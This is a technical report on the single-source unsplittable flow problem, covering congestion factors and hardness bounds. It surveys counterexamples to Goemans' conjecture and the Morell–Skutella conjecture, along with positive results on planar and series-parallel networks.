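Without the no-bottleneck assumption, Skutella rounds groups of similar demands separately, as Dinitz and colleagues did. The demands in a group differ by less than a factor of $\beta = 1 + 1/\sqrt2$, and the algorithm first shrinks them to a common size. Shrinking multiplies the fractional load by at most $\beta$. The leftover demands from the groups form a geometric series that adds at most $\beta^2/(\beta - 1)$ times the arc's capacity. This value of $\beta$ minimizes the sum of the two terms, which is then $3 + 2\sqrt2$. If the demands are divisible, the algorithm doesn't need to shrink them and the factor is 3.

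An efficient form of Goemans' conjecture would have lowered the congestion factor from 3 to 2. By our own calculation, it would also have cut the eight rounds to six, because two copies instead of four would have been enough for the small demands, as $u(a)/2 + u(a)/2 = u(a)$.

### Limits on any algorithm

Kolliopoulos reports a 2002 theorem of Erlebach and Hall that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can stay within the budget and guarantee a congestion factor of $2 - \varepsilon$ for any $\varepsilon > 0$. He states the result for networks that satisfy the no-bottleneck assumption. The best factor that an efficient algorithm can guarantee within a budget is therefore between 2 and 3. Without costs, the range is 3/2 to 2.

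If some arcs have less capacity than the largest demand, the problem is harder even without costs. Skutella proved that guaranteeing a factor below $(1 + \sqrt5)/2 \approx 1.618$ is then NP-hard. The proof turns a logical formula into a network. The formula is a list of clauses. Each clause contains several statements of the form "this variable is true" or "this variable is false", and at least one of them must hold. Deciding whether some assignment of truth values satisfies every clause is NP-complete.

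In the network, a demand of 1 must pass each variable along one of two chains, and using the "false" chain sets the variable to true. Each clause has a demand of $\delta = (\sqrt5 - 1)/2 \approx 0.618$, which must cross one arc on a chain representing a literal in that clause. Arcs on the chains have capacity 1, and all others have capacity $\delta$. If the large demand's route corresponds to a satisfying assignment, each clause's demand has a free arc to cross, and all demands fit within the capacities.

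If no satisfying assignment exists, every routing overloads an arc in at least one of two ways. Either a clause's demand shares an arc of capacity 1 with the large demand, giving a load-to-capacity ratio of $1 + \delta$, or the large demand uses an arc of capacity $\delta$, giving a ratio of $1/\delta$. Skutella chose $\delta$ to make the two ratios equal, at about 1.618.

In directed networks, two demands are enough to make the problem this hard. Replacing $\delta$ with a number just below 1 shows that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always route more than half of the greatest possible demand. Approximating the number of rounds within a factor below 2 is also NP-hard, because it is already hard to tell whether one round is enough. Skutella points out that this has little bearing on instances that need many rounds, for which an algorithm using at most one extra round might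 still exist.

### Is a factor of 2 still possible?

Kolliopoulos describes it as an open question whether a factor of 2 can be achieved within the budget, and so do Peng, Tan and Yang in *New algorithms for the minimum-cost single-source unsplittable flow problem*. The counterexamples to Goemans' conjecture do not rule this out.

The conjecture limits the load on an arc to $x(a) + d_{\max}$, while a congestion factor of 2 allows a load of up to $2u(a)$. Since the capacity $u(a)$ is at least as large as both $x(a)$ and $d_{\max}$, the second limit is looser unless all three are equal.

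In Rybin's instance, the capacities on the chain must be at least 24, 15 and 15, so doubling them allows loads of at least 48, 30 and 30. Every pair of cheap paths now fits:

| Terminals on cheap paths | Load on $s \to u$ (at most 48) | Load on $u \to v$ (at most 30) | Load on $v \to w$ (at most 30) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $t_1$ and $t_2$ | 40 | 25 | 10 | 30 |
| $t_1$ and $t_3$ | 30 | 30 | 15 | 30 |
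| $t_2$ and $t_3$ | 25 | 25 | 25 | 30 |

Changing the numbers on this graph cannot recreate the triangle of conflicts behind Rybin's counterexample. When $t_1$ and $t_3$ use their low-cost paths and $t_2$ uses its high-cost one, only $t_1$ and $t_3$ use the chain. No arc then carries more than $d_1 + d_3 \le 2d_{\max}$, which is within the doubled capacity, so $t_1$ and $t_3$ never conflict.

To rule out every other kind of failure, we have to show that the fractional flow is always a weighted average of unsplittable flows within the doubled capacities. As before, let $z_1, z_2, z_3$ be the flows on the cheap paths. Terminals $t_2$ and $t_3$ never conflict either, because together they put at most $2d_{\max}$ on any arc. The only possible conflict between two terminals is between $t_1$ and $t_2$ on $s \to u$, which $t_3$'s demand also crosses. If they do conflict, then

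$$d_1 + d_2 + d_3 > 2d_{\max} \qquad\text{and}\qquad d_1 + d_2 + d_3 > 2(z_1 + z_2 + d_3).$$

Suppose $d_1 \ge d_2$; the other case is symmetric. Since $d_{\max} \ge d_1$, the first inequality gives $d_1 < d_2 + d_3$. The second gives $z_1 + z_2 < (d_1 + d_2 - d_3)/2$, which is less than $d_2$ by the bound on $d_1$. The shares of $t_1$ and $t_2$ on cheap paths therefore sum to less than 1. A single conflict contains no odd cycle, so the fractional flow is then an average of the permitted choices.

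If $t_1$ and $t_2$ do not conflict, only the choice with all three terminals on cheap paths can break a limit, and only on $u \to v$. In that case,

$$d_1 + d_2 + d_3 > 2d_{\max} \qquad\text{and}\qquad d_1 + d_2 + d_3 > 2(z_1 + z_2 + z_3).$$

The first inequality implies that the two smaller demands together exceed the largest, so they make up more than half of the total. The second implies that the cheap paths carry less than half of the total, and so less than the two smaller demands combined. Even filling the smallest demands first would not fill two of them, so the three shares must add up to less than 2. The fractional flow is again an average, this time of the other seven choices.

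A factor of 2 at no extra cost is therefore achievable on Rybin's graph, whatever the demands, fractional flow and costs. The nine-vertex instance from Ge and colleagues is not a counterexample to this guarantee either. With capacities doubled, $t_1$, $t_2$ and $t_4$ can all take their cheap paths, for a cost of 780 against a fractional cost of 1559. The tightest arc is $v \to w$, where the load of 26 equals twice the smallest capacity that the no-bottleneck assumption allows. Afrasyab's networks satisfy Goemans' conjecture, so they satisfy this weaker guarantee too.

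These calculations settle only one graph and a few instances. A network on which a factor of 2 fails would need an arc carrying at least three demands, because two demands total at most $2d_{\max}$. Conflicts among three demands do occur, as with $t_1$, $t_2$ and $t_3$ on $s \to u$, and the calculations do not rule out that such conflicts combine into a counterexample on a larger graph.

Such a network would also need an arc whose capacity is less than about 2.91 times the largest demand, $d_{\max}$. If every capacity is at least $r\,d_{\max}$, Skutella's finer rounding gives a congestion factor of $\sqrt2 + (1 + 1/\sqrt2)/r$, which is at most 2 when $r \ge (3 + 2\sqrt2)/2 \approx 2.91$.

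Suppose that in some network, every unsplittable flow within the doubled capacities costs more than the fractional flow. This would rule out proofs that compare the result with the fractional flow, as Skutella's does, but a suitable algorithm could still exist. The algorithm's congestion factor only has to be within a factor of 2 of that of the best unsplittable flow within the budget, which might be higher than that of the fractional flow.

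A weaker version of Goemans' conjecture cannot settle the question by itself. If an additive violation of $\lambda d_{\max}$ were always enough to preserve cost, the congestion factor would be $1 + \lambda$. Rybin's graph rules out every $\lambda$ below 9/8, so the best factor this argument can give is 17/8, or 2.125, which would still improve on 3. Traub and colleagues proved that a violation of $2d_{\max}$ is enough for planar acyclic networks, but this gives a factor of 3, which is no improvement.

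### Two paths per terminal

Kolliopoulos proved in 2005 that an approximation factor of 2 is achievable within the budget if each terminal may receive its demand along two paths. The proof makes the no-bottleneck assumption and does not use Goemans' conjecture.

A simple approach is to cut each demand in half and apply Skutella's algorithm to the halves. The largest demand is then $d_{\max}/2$, so the load is below $2x(a) + d_{\max}/2$ and the congestion factor is 2.5. Kolliopoulos improved this by choosing pieces that are already divisible.

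After scaling, no demand exceeds 1 and no capacity is below 1. The first piece of each demand is the largest power of one half that fits into it, and the second is the largest that fits into what remains. A demand of exactly 1 becomes two pieces of 1/2, and a demand of 0.9 becomes pieces of 1/2 and 1/4. The two pieces cover at least three quarters of the demand.

As in Skutella's method, the algorithm removes the uncovered part from the most expensive paths. It then routes the pieces with the algorithm for divisible demands, which adds at most 1/2 to any arc, and scales up the flow on each terminal's paths to restore the full demand. For the demand of 0.9, the two paths end up carrying 0.6 and 0.3. The scaling factor is never more than 4/3, so the load on an arc of capacity $u(a)$ is at most

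$$\tfrac43\left(u(a) + \tfrac12\right) = \tfrac43 u(a) + \tfrac23 \le 2u(a).$$

### Did any theorem depend on the conjecture?

Researchers often cited Goemans' conjecture as a goal, but no published theorem appears to assume it. Its disproof therefore does not seem to invalidate the proof of any existing approximation guarantee.

Results on relaxed versions of the problem were the most likely to depend on the conjecture. *Single-source k-splittable min-cost flows* (Salazar and Skutella, 2009) studies flows in which each terminal may use up to $k$ paths. It cites the open question about cost as motivation for its approximation result, but not as an assumption. Kolliopoulos's theorem for two paths uses only the algorithm for divisible demands and Skutella's method for removing expensive flow.

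The weaker theorem in *Convex combinations of single source unsplittable flows* is also still valid. By this theorem, any fractional flow is a weighted average of unsplittable flows that may serve modified demands. According to Traub and colleagues, each demand changes by at most a factor of 2, and the modified demands average to the original ones. The 2007 paper also reported preliminary computations that supported Goemans' conjecture.

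Swamy and colleagues did prove a conditional theorem about cost, but its assumption is the Morell–Skutella conjecture.

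## Planar and series-parallel networks

One can also restrict the shape of the network instead of the demands. A network is planar if it can be drawn on a flat sheet with no two arcs crossing. Goemans' conjecture was also open for planar networks until Rybin's counterexample disproved it in that case.

### Why the counterexample is planar

Each terminal in Rybin's graph touches exactly two arcs. If we erase a terminal and join its two neighbours with a line, we don't change whether the graph can be drawn without crossings, because the terminal can go back anywhere on that line. Erasing $t_1$ joins $s$ to $v$, erasing $t_2$ joins $s$ to $w$, and erasing $t_3$ joins $u$ to $w$. The chain already joins $s$ to $u$, $u$ to $v$ and $v$ to $w$.

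These six lines connect every pair of the four remaining vertices, forming the complete graph $K_4$, which we can draw without crossings as a triangle $u, v, w$ with $s$ in the middle. Afrasyab pointed out this reduction and confirmed it with a program. Rybin's network also has no directed cycles, so the conjecture fails even for planar acyclic networks.

The nine-vertex counterexample from Ge and colleagues is planar too. Erasing its four terminals leaves the source with two neighbours, and erasing the source in the same way leaves $K_4$ again, with one edge doubled.

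### What still holds on planar networks

Traub and colleagues proved two theorems about planar acyclic networks. For any fractional flow $x$, some unsplittable flow $y$ satisfies

$$x(a) - d_{\max} \le y(a) \le x(a) + d_{\max} \quad\text{on every arc } a.$$

For any fractional flow and any costs, some unsplittable flow costs no more than $x$ and satisfies

$$x(a) - 2d_{\max} \le y(a) \le x(a) + 2d_{\max} \quad\text{on every arc } a.$$

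Polynomial-time algorithms find both flows. The first theorem proves the Morell–Skutella conjecture for planar acyclic networks. Its constant is the best possible, because the warehouse networks that make the 1999 bound tight are planar and acyclic.

Majthoub Almoghrabi and colleagues note that the second theorem can also be stated without costs: the fractional flow is a weighted average of unsplittable flows that all stay within $2d_{\max}$ of it.

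Rybin's instance is consistent with both theorems. The second theorem allows 30 extra units on each arc, and all eight unsplittable flows stay within that limit, including the one with zero cost.

### From a drawing to a numbered list

The proof turns the network into a numbered list of paths. It first divides the fractional flow into paths from the source to the terminals that may touch or share arcs but never cross. It then numbers them in the order in which they leave the source, going counterclockwise. With $s$ in the middle of the triangle, the six paths in Rybin's instance have this order:

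1. the cheap path of $t_3$
2. the cheap path of $t_2$
3. the cheap path of $t_1$
4. the costly path of $t_1$
5. the costly path of $t_2$
6. the costly path of $t_3$

The paths of different terminals never alternate in such a list. Two paths to the same terminal form a closed curve, and any other terminal lies on one side of it. A path that starts on the other side must cross the curve to reach that terminal. In Rybin's instance, the paths of $t_1$ are therefore nested inside those of $t_2$, which are nested inside those of $t_3$.

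Each arc also corresponds to a run of consecutive paths. Paths 1 and 2 use $v \to w$, and paths 1 to 3 use $u \to v$. Paths 6, 1, 2 and 3 use $s \to u$, which is also a run because the list is circular. In other networks, some arcs correspond to a run only after we add or remove all the paths of certain terminals. This doesn't affect the comparison, because a terminal's paths together carry its whole demand in both the fractional and the unsplittable flow. For example, removing both of $t_3$'s paths from the run for $s \to u$ leaves only paths 2 and 3. Because $t_3$'s demand cancels in this way, $t_1$ and $t_2$ can conflict on that arc whichever path $t_3$ uses.

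The task is now to choose one path per terminal so that, in every run of consecutive paths, the total demand on the chosen paths is close to the total fractional flow. This is a problem in discrepancy theory, which studies how closely all-or-nothing choices can match given fractions on many overlapping groups at once.

### The algorithm without costs

The algorithm goes through the list and tracks a surplus, which is the total demand on the paths chosen so far minus the total fractional flow on all paths considered so far. It chooses a path if the surplus would then be at most $d_{\max}/2$ and skips it otherwise, with two exceptions. Once a terminal has a path, the algorithm skips that terminal's remaining paths. If it reaches a terminal's last path and has chosen none of the others, it chooses that one.

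On Rybin's instance, where $d_{\max}/2 = 7.5$, our own calculation gives:

| Path | Fractional flow | Demand sent | Surplus afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: $t_3$ cheap | 5 | 0 | −5 |
| 2: $t_2$ cheap | 4 | 10 | 1 |
| 3: $t_1$ cheap | 5 | 0 | −4 |
| 4: $t_1$ costly | 10 | 15 | 1 |
| 5: $t_2$ costly | 6 | 0 | −5 |
| 6: $t_3$ costly | 10 | 15 | 0 |

The surplus always stays between $-d_{\max}/2$ and $d_{\max}/2$. When the algorithm has a free choice, the surplus after taking the path and the surplus after skipping it differ by the terminal's demand, which is at most $d_{\max}$. One is above the current surplus and the other below it, so at least one is within the range.

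The nesting makes the forced choices safe. Between two paths of the same terminal, every other terminal has either all its paths or none, so the other terminals have no net effect on the surplus there. After the algorithm has chosen a path for a terminal, skipping the later ones only brings the surplus back towards its value before the terminal's first path. If the algorithm has skipped all the earlier paths, taking the last one restores exactly that value.

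The change in an arc's load equals the surplus at the end of the arc's run minus the surplus just before its start. Both values are within $d_{\max}/2$ of zero, so the load changes by at most $d_{\max}$. On $s \to u$, for example, the surplus goes from −5 before path 2 to −4 after path 3, so the load rises from 24 to 25.

The algorithm ignores costs. Here it finds an unsplittable flow that costs 60, two more than the fractional flow.

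### Where the factor of 2 enters

For the version with costs, Traub and colleagues first solve a special case in which every terminal has two paths and sends half its demand along each. Choosing one path for a terminal adds half its demand to the surplus along that path and subtracts half along the other. Switching every terminal to its other path therefore changes the sign of the surplus but not its size. The two selections average to the fractional flow, so at least one of them costs no more than the fractional flow.

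Suppose each terminal in Rybin's instance sent half its demand along its cheap path. The fractional flow would cost 45. The algorithm without costs would put only $t_3$ on its cheap path, for a cost of 60. The opposite selection puts $t_1$ and $t_2$ on their cheap paths and costs 30. Its largest excess is 12.5 units, on $s \to u$, which is less than $d_{\max}$. The same argument proves Goemans' conjecture on any planar network when the non-crossing paths split every demand in half.

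Other fractions require several rounds. Suppose a terminal sends a quarter of its demand along one path and three quarters along another. The first round moves a quarter from one path to the other, which leaves either half on each path or all of the demand on one. A second round combines any remaining halves. If a terminal has more than two paths with an odd number of quarters, the algorithm pairs those paths in order, which preserves the nesting.

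Each round is a half-and-half problem on a smaller scale, so the algorithm can always pick a direction that does not raise the cost. But the errors add up across rounds. The round for halves can change the surplus by $d_{\max}/2$, the round for quarters by $d_{\max}/4$, and so on.

| | Largest surplus | Largest change in load |
|---|---|---|
| Without costs | $\tfrac12 d_{\max}$ | $d_{\max}$ |
| With costs, equal halves only | $\tfrac12 d_{\max}$ | $d_{\max}$ |
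| With costs, any fractions | $\left(\tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac18 + \dots\right)d_{\max} = d_{\max}$ | $2d_{\max}$ |

Fractions such as 1/3 have no finite binary expansion, so the algorithm first rounds them to a large number of binary digits and assigns the small remainder to the terminal's cheapest path. With enough digits, the extra error is too small to affect the final bound, because an unsplittable flow has only finitely many possible loads.

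### Between 9/8 and 2

Rybin's graph is planar and acyclic, so its lower bound applies here. Allowing a violation of less than $\tfrac98 d_{\max}$ is not always enough to preserve cost. The smallest multiple of $d_{\max}$ that always works on planar acyclic networks is therefore between 9/8 and 2.

Traub and colleagues had hoped to reach $d_{\max}$, and described two natural approaches along with examples that rule them out. One was to keep the surplus within $d_{\max}/2$ even with costs. This is impossible even for a single terminal. Suppose the terminal sends a tiny share $\varepsilon$ of its demand along a free path and the rest along a path with a positive cost. Only the free path costs no more than this split flow, and choosing it raises the surplus to $(1 - \varepsilon)d_{\max}$.

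The other idea was to improve the half-and-half case. If every run of paths could stay within $d_{\max}/2$ there, the rounds would add up to $d_{\max}$ instead of $2d_{\max}$. Their counterexample has three terminals with demands 2, 1 and 2, each split evenly between two paths. The third terminal's paths are nested inside the second's, which are nested inside the first's. Any choice of paths leaves some run off by at least 1.5, or $\tfrac34 d_{\max}$, so adding up the rounds in the same way cannot give a bound below $\tfrac32 d_{\max}$.

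Rybin's instance has the same arrangement of three nested terminals with two paths each and the smallest demand in the middle. The 2023 example is not a counterexample to Goemans' conjecture, since its demands are split into equal halves. A counterexample on Rybin's graph requires the smallest demand to be more than half the largest, so no fractional flow with demands of 2, 1 and 2 gives one. Changing the demands and the fractions was enough to turn this arrangement into a counterexample.

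Proving an upper bound between 9/8 and 2 would require either a better way to combine the rounds or a method that handles all the fractions at once. Raising the lower bound would require a different planar graph, because 9/8 is the exact limit for Rybin's graph.

### Graphs of bounded genus

The journal version of the planar work, which Ramos and colleagues cite as *Single-source unsplittable flows in planar and bounded-genus graphs*, also covers graphs whose genus is at most a fixed number. The genus of a graph is the smallest number of handles a sphere needs for the graph to be drawn on it without crossings. Planar graphs have genus 0, and nonplanar graphs that can be drawn on the surface of a doughnut without crossings have genus 1. The journal version appeared online on 22 July 2026, the day Rybin announced the counterexample.

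The planar argument relies on every closed curve dividing the surface into separate sides, so it does not carry over unchanged to a doughnut, where a curve that runs once through the hole leaves the surface in one piece. Two paths to one terminal can form such a curve, and a second terminal can then receive non-crossing paths that leave the source on both sides of the curve. The paths of the two terminals can therefore alternate in the list, so the surplus no longer has to return to its earlier value when the algorithm makes a forced choice.

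The lower bound of 9/8 does carry over, since every planar graph also belongs to each of these larger classes.

### Series-parallel networks

On series-parallel networks, Goemans' conjecture is true. Majthoub Almoghrabi and colleagues define these networks recursively. Each one has a start vertex and an end vertex, and the simplest is a single arc from one to the other. Two series-parallel networks form a larger one in either of two ways:

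- **In series:** the end vertex of the first becomes the start vertex of the second.
- **In parallel:** the two share both their start vertex and their end vertex.

The smaller networks that appear along the way are the components of the larger one.

Their main theorem is that every fractional flow on such a network is a weighted average of unsplittable flows in which the load on each arc differs from the fractional load by less than $d_{\max}$. For these networks, this implies Goemans' conjecture and a stronger version by Morell and Skutella that includes the lower bounds.

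The theorem also covers demands with different sources and destinations, for which no bound of this kind holds on general networks. These demands are easier to handle here because they can be broken into simpler ones. If every path from a demand's source to its destination passes through some vertex $v$, we can replace the demand with two, one ending at $v$ and one starting there. Repeating this step leaves demands that each run from the start to the end of some component. We can then compute an ordinary flow without tracking which goods belong to which demand, and assign them afterwards.

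### How swapping replaces splitting

The proof of the main theorem begins by exchanging flow between demands without changing the load on any arc. Suppose two orders, of 6 and 4 tonnes, travel from the same depot to the same town, each split equally between a north road and a south road. Each road then carries 5 tonnes. If 2 tonnes of the larger order move from the south road to the north road, and 2 tonnes of the smaller order move the other way, both roads still carry 5 tonnes. The smaller order is now entirely on the south road, and only the larger one is split, with 5 tonnes north and 1 south.

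The planner can then send the whole larger order north with probability 5/6 and south with probability 1/6. The roads carry 6 and 4 tonnes in the first case, and 0 and 10 in the second. Each road carries 5 tonnes on average, and its load always differs from that average by less than 6 tonnes, the largest demand.

Majthoub Almoghrabi and colleagues showed that repeated swaps can bring any fractional flow into a form where at most two demands are split in any component. A demand is split in a component if only part of it passes through that component. This form is easy to round with an error of at most $2d_{\max}$, because each of the two split demands contributes at most $d_{\max}$. Most of the work in the proof is reducing the error to $d_{\max}$.

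A short calculation shows why the smaller error is possible with two split demands. Let $p$ and $q$ be the shares of the two demands that pass through a component. If $p + q \le 1$, we can send the first demand through with probability $p$, the second with probability $q$, and neither otherwise. If $p + q > 1$, we can send both through with probability $p + q - 1$ and exactly one otherwise. In both cases, the average flow through the component is correct and the actual flow is within $d_{\max}$ of it. The harder part is making these random choices consistent across nested components.

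Rybin's graph does not allow the swaps, which require two demands that can both use either of two parallel routes between the same pair of vertices. Each demand in the graph can use either the chain or an arc that no other demand can use. All three demands therefore stay split on the chain, and three split demands are enough to create the triangle of conflicts.

### Where the conjecture begins to fail

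Rybin's network is not series-parallel, because it has three vertices without outgoing arcs and a series-parallel network has only one. Adding arcs from these three vertices to a common end vertex would not make it series-parallel, because the graph already contains a subdivision of $K_4$ (a copy of $K_4$ with possible extra vertices along its edges). No series-parallel network contains one, since series and parallel joins connect networks at no more than two vertices and $K_4$ stays connected after the removal of any two of its vertices.

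$K_4$ is also the smallest obstruction to being series-parallel. By a classical result, if we ignore arc directions, a graph can be built by series and parallel joins, together with joining pieces at single vertices, exactly when it has no $K_4$ minor. In this sense, the conjecture already fails on the simplest networks that are not series-parallel.

All 12 ways of placing three shortcuts on Rybin's tree, counting $t_2$ and $t_3$ as interchangeable, fit this pattern. To complete $K_4$, the shortcuts must supply the three missing lines, from $s$ to $v$, from $s$ to $w$ and from $u$ to $w$. The line from $s$ to $v$ can only come from $t_1$, and the other two must come from $t_2$ and $t_3$. Only Rybin's placement provides all three lines, and Ge and colleagues found that it is also the only placement that allows a counterexample.

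However, the theorem for series-parallel networks does not cover all networks without a $K_4$, because it also restricts arc directions. The delivery network with two warehouses and three customers contains no $K_4$, but joining its three end vertices to a common end vertex creates one, whose corners are the two warehouses and any two of the customers.

Goemans' conjecture still holds on every delivery network of this type, with any number of customers. Swapping flow between customers at the two warehouses leaves the loads on the main roads unchanged, and can continue until at most one order is split. The swaps change the loads on the local roads, but each local road serves one customer, so its load can never exceed its limit. Choosing the swaps at random can also keep the average load on every local road at its original value. Sending the last split order entirely through one warehouse then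 changes the load on each main road by less than $d_{\max}$.

It remains open whether the conjecture holds on every acyclic network without a $K_4$. The known theorems do not cover all of these networks, and both counterexamples that this report describes in full contain a $K_4$.

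## Bounding load from above and below

Goemans' conjecture limits how far the load on an arc may rise but allows it to fall to zero. A planner may also need a minimum load, for example if a haulier's contract guarantees a certain tonnage on each road. Morell and Skutella therefore asked for an unsplittable flow whose load on each arc is neither far above nor far below that of the fractional flow.

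### The two conjectures

The Morell–Skutella conjecture is that for every fractional flow $x$ on an acyclic network, some unsplittable flow $y$ satisfies

$$x(a) - d_{\max} \le y(a) \le x(a) + d_{\max} \quad\text{on every arc } a.$$

Their stronger conjecture adds that, for any arc costs, some such $y$ costs no more than $x$. Like Goemans' conjecture, it can be stated equivalently without costs, as the claim that $x$ is a weighted average of unsplittable flows that all satisfy the two-sided bound.

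Both conjectures are false. Rybin's instance disproves the version with costs, and a larger network that Bérczi and colleagues published in August 2026 disproves the version without costs.

### Why the network must be acyclic

Cancelling flow around a directed cycle is harmless when only increases in load are limited, but it can violate lower limits because it reduces the load on the cycle's arcs, and the reduction can be arbitrarily large.

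Traub and colleagues give an example with a single terminal of demand $d$ and two routes from the source. The fractional flow sends half the demand along each route and circulates a further $(\lambda+1)d$ units around a directed triangle attached to each. An unsplittable flow uses only one route, so it misses the other route's triangle, and the load there falls by $(\lambda+1)d$. Since $\lambda$ can be any positive number, no fixed multiple of $d_{\max}$ bounds this drop on networks with cycles.

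One could instead start from a list of minimum loads and look for an unsplittable flow that comes near them whenever some unsplittable flow meets them all. Traub and colleagues proved that this is NP-hard on networks with cycles. They reduce from the problem of finding two paths with no vertex in common, one from $p_1$ to $q_1$ and the other from $p_2$ to $q_2$. They make $p_1$ the source, add an arc from $q_1$ to $p_2$ with a minimum load of $k$, and attach $k$ terminals of demand 1 to $q_2$.

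If the two paths exist, the new arc links them into one path that all $k$ terminals can share, so the arc can carry $k$ units. If they do not exist, no path from the source to a terminal can cross the new arc, so its load is always zero. An algorithm that tells these cases apart would solve the two-path problem, which is NP-complete. The reduction does not prove hardness on acyclic networks, because the two-path problem has a polynomial-time algorithm there.

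### The lower bound alone

Morell and Skutella proved that for every fractional flow $x$ on an acyclic network, some unsplittable flow $y$ satisfies $y(a) \ge x(a) - d_{\max}$ on every arc $a$. The 1999 algorithm does not guarantee this lower bound. In their example, three terminals of demand 1 receive almost all their flow over one shared arc, which carries $3 - 3\varepsilon$ units. Each round of the algorithm removes $1 - \varepsilon$ units from that arc, until it is empty. With more terminals, the decrease can be any multiple of $d_{\max}$.

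Their proof starts from an arbitrary unsplittable flow and reroutes one terminal at a time. If a terminal's path passes through a vertex $v$, the part from the source to $v$ can be replaced with any other path to $v$, but only if every arc on the original part carries at least its fractional load. The rest of the route stays the same.

An arc can therefore lose flow only while its load is at least $x(a)$, and it loses at most one demand at a time, so once its load has reached $x(a)$, the load can never drop below $x(a) - d_{\max}$. Most of the proof shows that, for any arc, some sequence of these moves brings the load up to $x(a)$. Doing this for each arc in turn produces the required flow.

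Reversing the condition gives a one-page proof of the 1999 theorem. Under the reversed condition, a terminal may switch to a new path from the source to $v$ only if every arc on that path carries at most its fractional load. After the switch, each of those arcs exceeds its fractional load by at most one demand.

These proofs do not give fast algorithms. For the upper bound, Morell and Skutella's limit on the number of reroutings grows exponentially with the number of vertices, although they conjecture that a polynomial number is enough for either bound. They also thought that the 1999 techniques could not handle lower bounds. Traub and colleagues later noted that one can adjust the 1999 algorithm to give the same lower bound, as Debgupta, Morell and Skutella did for several sources.

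The lower bound cannot be tightened. Suppose nine customers each want 1 tonne and can receive it through any of ten warehouses. A fractional flow can divide every order equally among the warehouses, so each warehouse's main road carries 0.9 tonnes. Nine whole orders can use at most nine of the ten roads, so at least one road loses its entire load, 0.9 of the largest demand. As the number of customers grows, with always one more warehouse than customers, this loss approaches $d_{\max}$.

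The theorem also helps a planner who must meet minimum loads in full and may serve each order more than once. If the fractional load $x(a)$ is at least $d_{\max}$ on every arc $a$, serving each order twice is enough. Doubling the fractional flow gives loads of $2x(a)$, and the theorem guarantees an unsplittable flow for two copies of each order that carries at least $2x(a) - d_{\max} \ge x(a)$ on every arc.

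### Both bounds together

Morell and Skutella proved the stronger conjecture, including costs, for demands that divide one another. Each rounding step can lower a load by no more than it can raise one, so the same telescoping sum limits both increases and decreases to $d_{\max}$.

For arbitrary demands and no costs, they proved the weaker bounds

$$\tfrac12 x(a) - d_{\max} \le y(a) \le 2x(a) + d_{\max}.$$

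The method resembles Skutella's 2002 algorithm for arbitrary demands, except in how it shrinks the fractional flow. The 2002 algorithm takes flow from the most expensive paths, which protects the budget but could drain an arc. Morell and Skutella instead shrink the flow so that every arc keeps at least half its load, which is always possible because each demand shrinks by less than half. For an arc with a load of $10d_{\max}$, their result allows a load from $4d_{\max}$ to $21d_{\max}$, whereas the conjecture would have allowed only $9d_{\max}$ to $11d_{\max}$.

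Traub and colleagues proved that the conjecture without costs also holds on planar acyclic networks. Majthoub Almoghrabi and colleagues proved the version with costs on series-parallel networks. In *Weighted Chairman Assignment and Flow-Time Scheduling*, Liu and Reis confirmed another special case of the version without costs, one that comes from assigning weighted tasks.

### What Rybin's instance disproves

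The stronger conjecture keeps the limits on load and cost in Goemans' conjecture and adds lower limits on load, so any unsplittable flow that meets its limits also meets those in Goemans' conjecture. Rybin's network is acyclic and has no unsplittable flow that meets the limits in Goemans' conjecture, so it disproves both conjectures.

The instance does not affect the version of the conjecture without costs. The planar algorithm finds an unsplittable flow for it that changes no load by more than 6 units, and the two-sided bound allows 15.

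The version without costs therefore survived Rybin's announcement, but only for a few weeks.

### The gadget network

For each whole number $k \ge 4$, Bérczi and colleagues built a network from $k$ identical parts called gadgets. The network has $k+1$ central terminals. Each demands $8k$, the largest demand in the network, and can receive it through any gadget. Each gadget has three terminals of its own, two with demand $8k$ and one with demand $6k-2$.

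The flow values in their proof fit together as follows. A gadget has two chains that start at the source, $s \to a_1 \to a_2 \to a_3$ on the left and $s \to b_1 \to b_2 \to b_3$ on the right. The vertices $a_2$ and $b_2$ both have an arc to a hub $h$, which all the gadgets share and which leads to the central terminals. The gadget's own terminals are $p$, $m$ and $q$:

- $p$ demands $8k$ and has incoming arcs from $a_1$ and $b_3$.
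- $q$ demands $8k$ and has incoming arcs from $b_1$ and $a_3$.
- $m$ demands $6k-2$ and has incoming arcs from $a_3$ and $b_3$.

The right chain mirrors the left, with $p$ and $q$ exchanged, so it is enough to list the loads on the left.

| Arc | Fractional load | Load when $k=4$ | Demands that can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s \to a_1$ | $15k+3$ | 63 | all |
| $a_1 \to p$ | $2k+2$ | 10 | $p$ |
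| $a_1 \to a_2$ | $13k+1$ | 53 | central, $m$, $q$ |
| $a_2 \to h$ | $4k+4$ | 20 | central |
| $a_2 \to a_3$ | $9k-3$ | 33 | $m$, $q$ |
| $a_3 \to m$ | $3k-1$ | 11 | $m$ |
| $a_3 \to q$ | $6k-2$ | 22 | $q$ |

Each of the network's $2k$ chains sends $4k+4$ units to the hub. The total, $8k(k+1)$ units, equals the combined demand of the central terminals.

### Why every unsplittable flow strays too far

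The proof shows that every unsplittable flow changes some load by at least $9k-3$. If two central terminals share a chain, they put $16k$ units on the arc into the hub. That arc's fractional load is $4k+4$, so its load increases by $12k-4$, which is at least $9k-3$.

If each chain serves at most one central terminal, some gadget must still serve two, one on each chain, because there are $k+1$ central terminals and only $k$ gadgets. In that gadget, $m$ uses one of the chains. By symmetry we can suppose it is the left one. The choices left for $p$ and $q$ then all cause a change of exactly $9k-3$ on some arc:

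| Choice | Arc | Load | Fractional load | When $k=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $q$ uses the left chain | $a_1 \to a_2$ | $22k-2$ | $13k+1$ | 86 against 53 |
| $q$ uses the right chain, $p$ the left | $b_2 \to b_3$ | $0$ | $9k-3$ | 0 against 33 |
| $p$ and $q$ both use the right chain | $s \to b_1$ | $24k$ | $15k+3$ | 96 against 63 |

When $q$ uses the left chain, the arc $a_1 \to a_2$ carries $8k$ units for a central terminal, $8k$ for $q$ and $6k-2$ for $m$. To reduce that load, $q$ must move to the right chain, which it leaves at $b_1$. Then only $p$ can use $b_2 \to b_3$. If $p$ stays on the left, $b_2 \to b_3$ is empty. If $p$ moves to the right, it joins $q$ and a central terminal on $s \to b_1$, and their three demands of $8k$ overload that arc.

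A gadget can therefore serve at most one central terminal without a change of $9k-3$ or more, and the network has one central terminal too many. Measured against the largest demand, the forced change is

$$\frac{9k-3}{8k} = \frac98 - \frac{3}{8k}.$$

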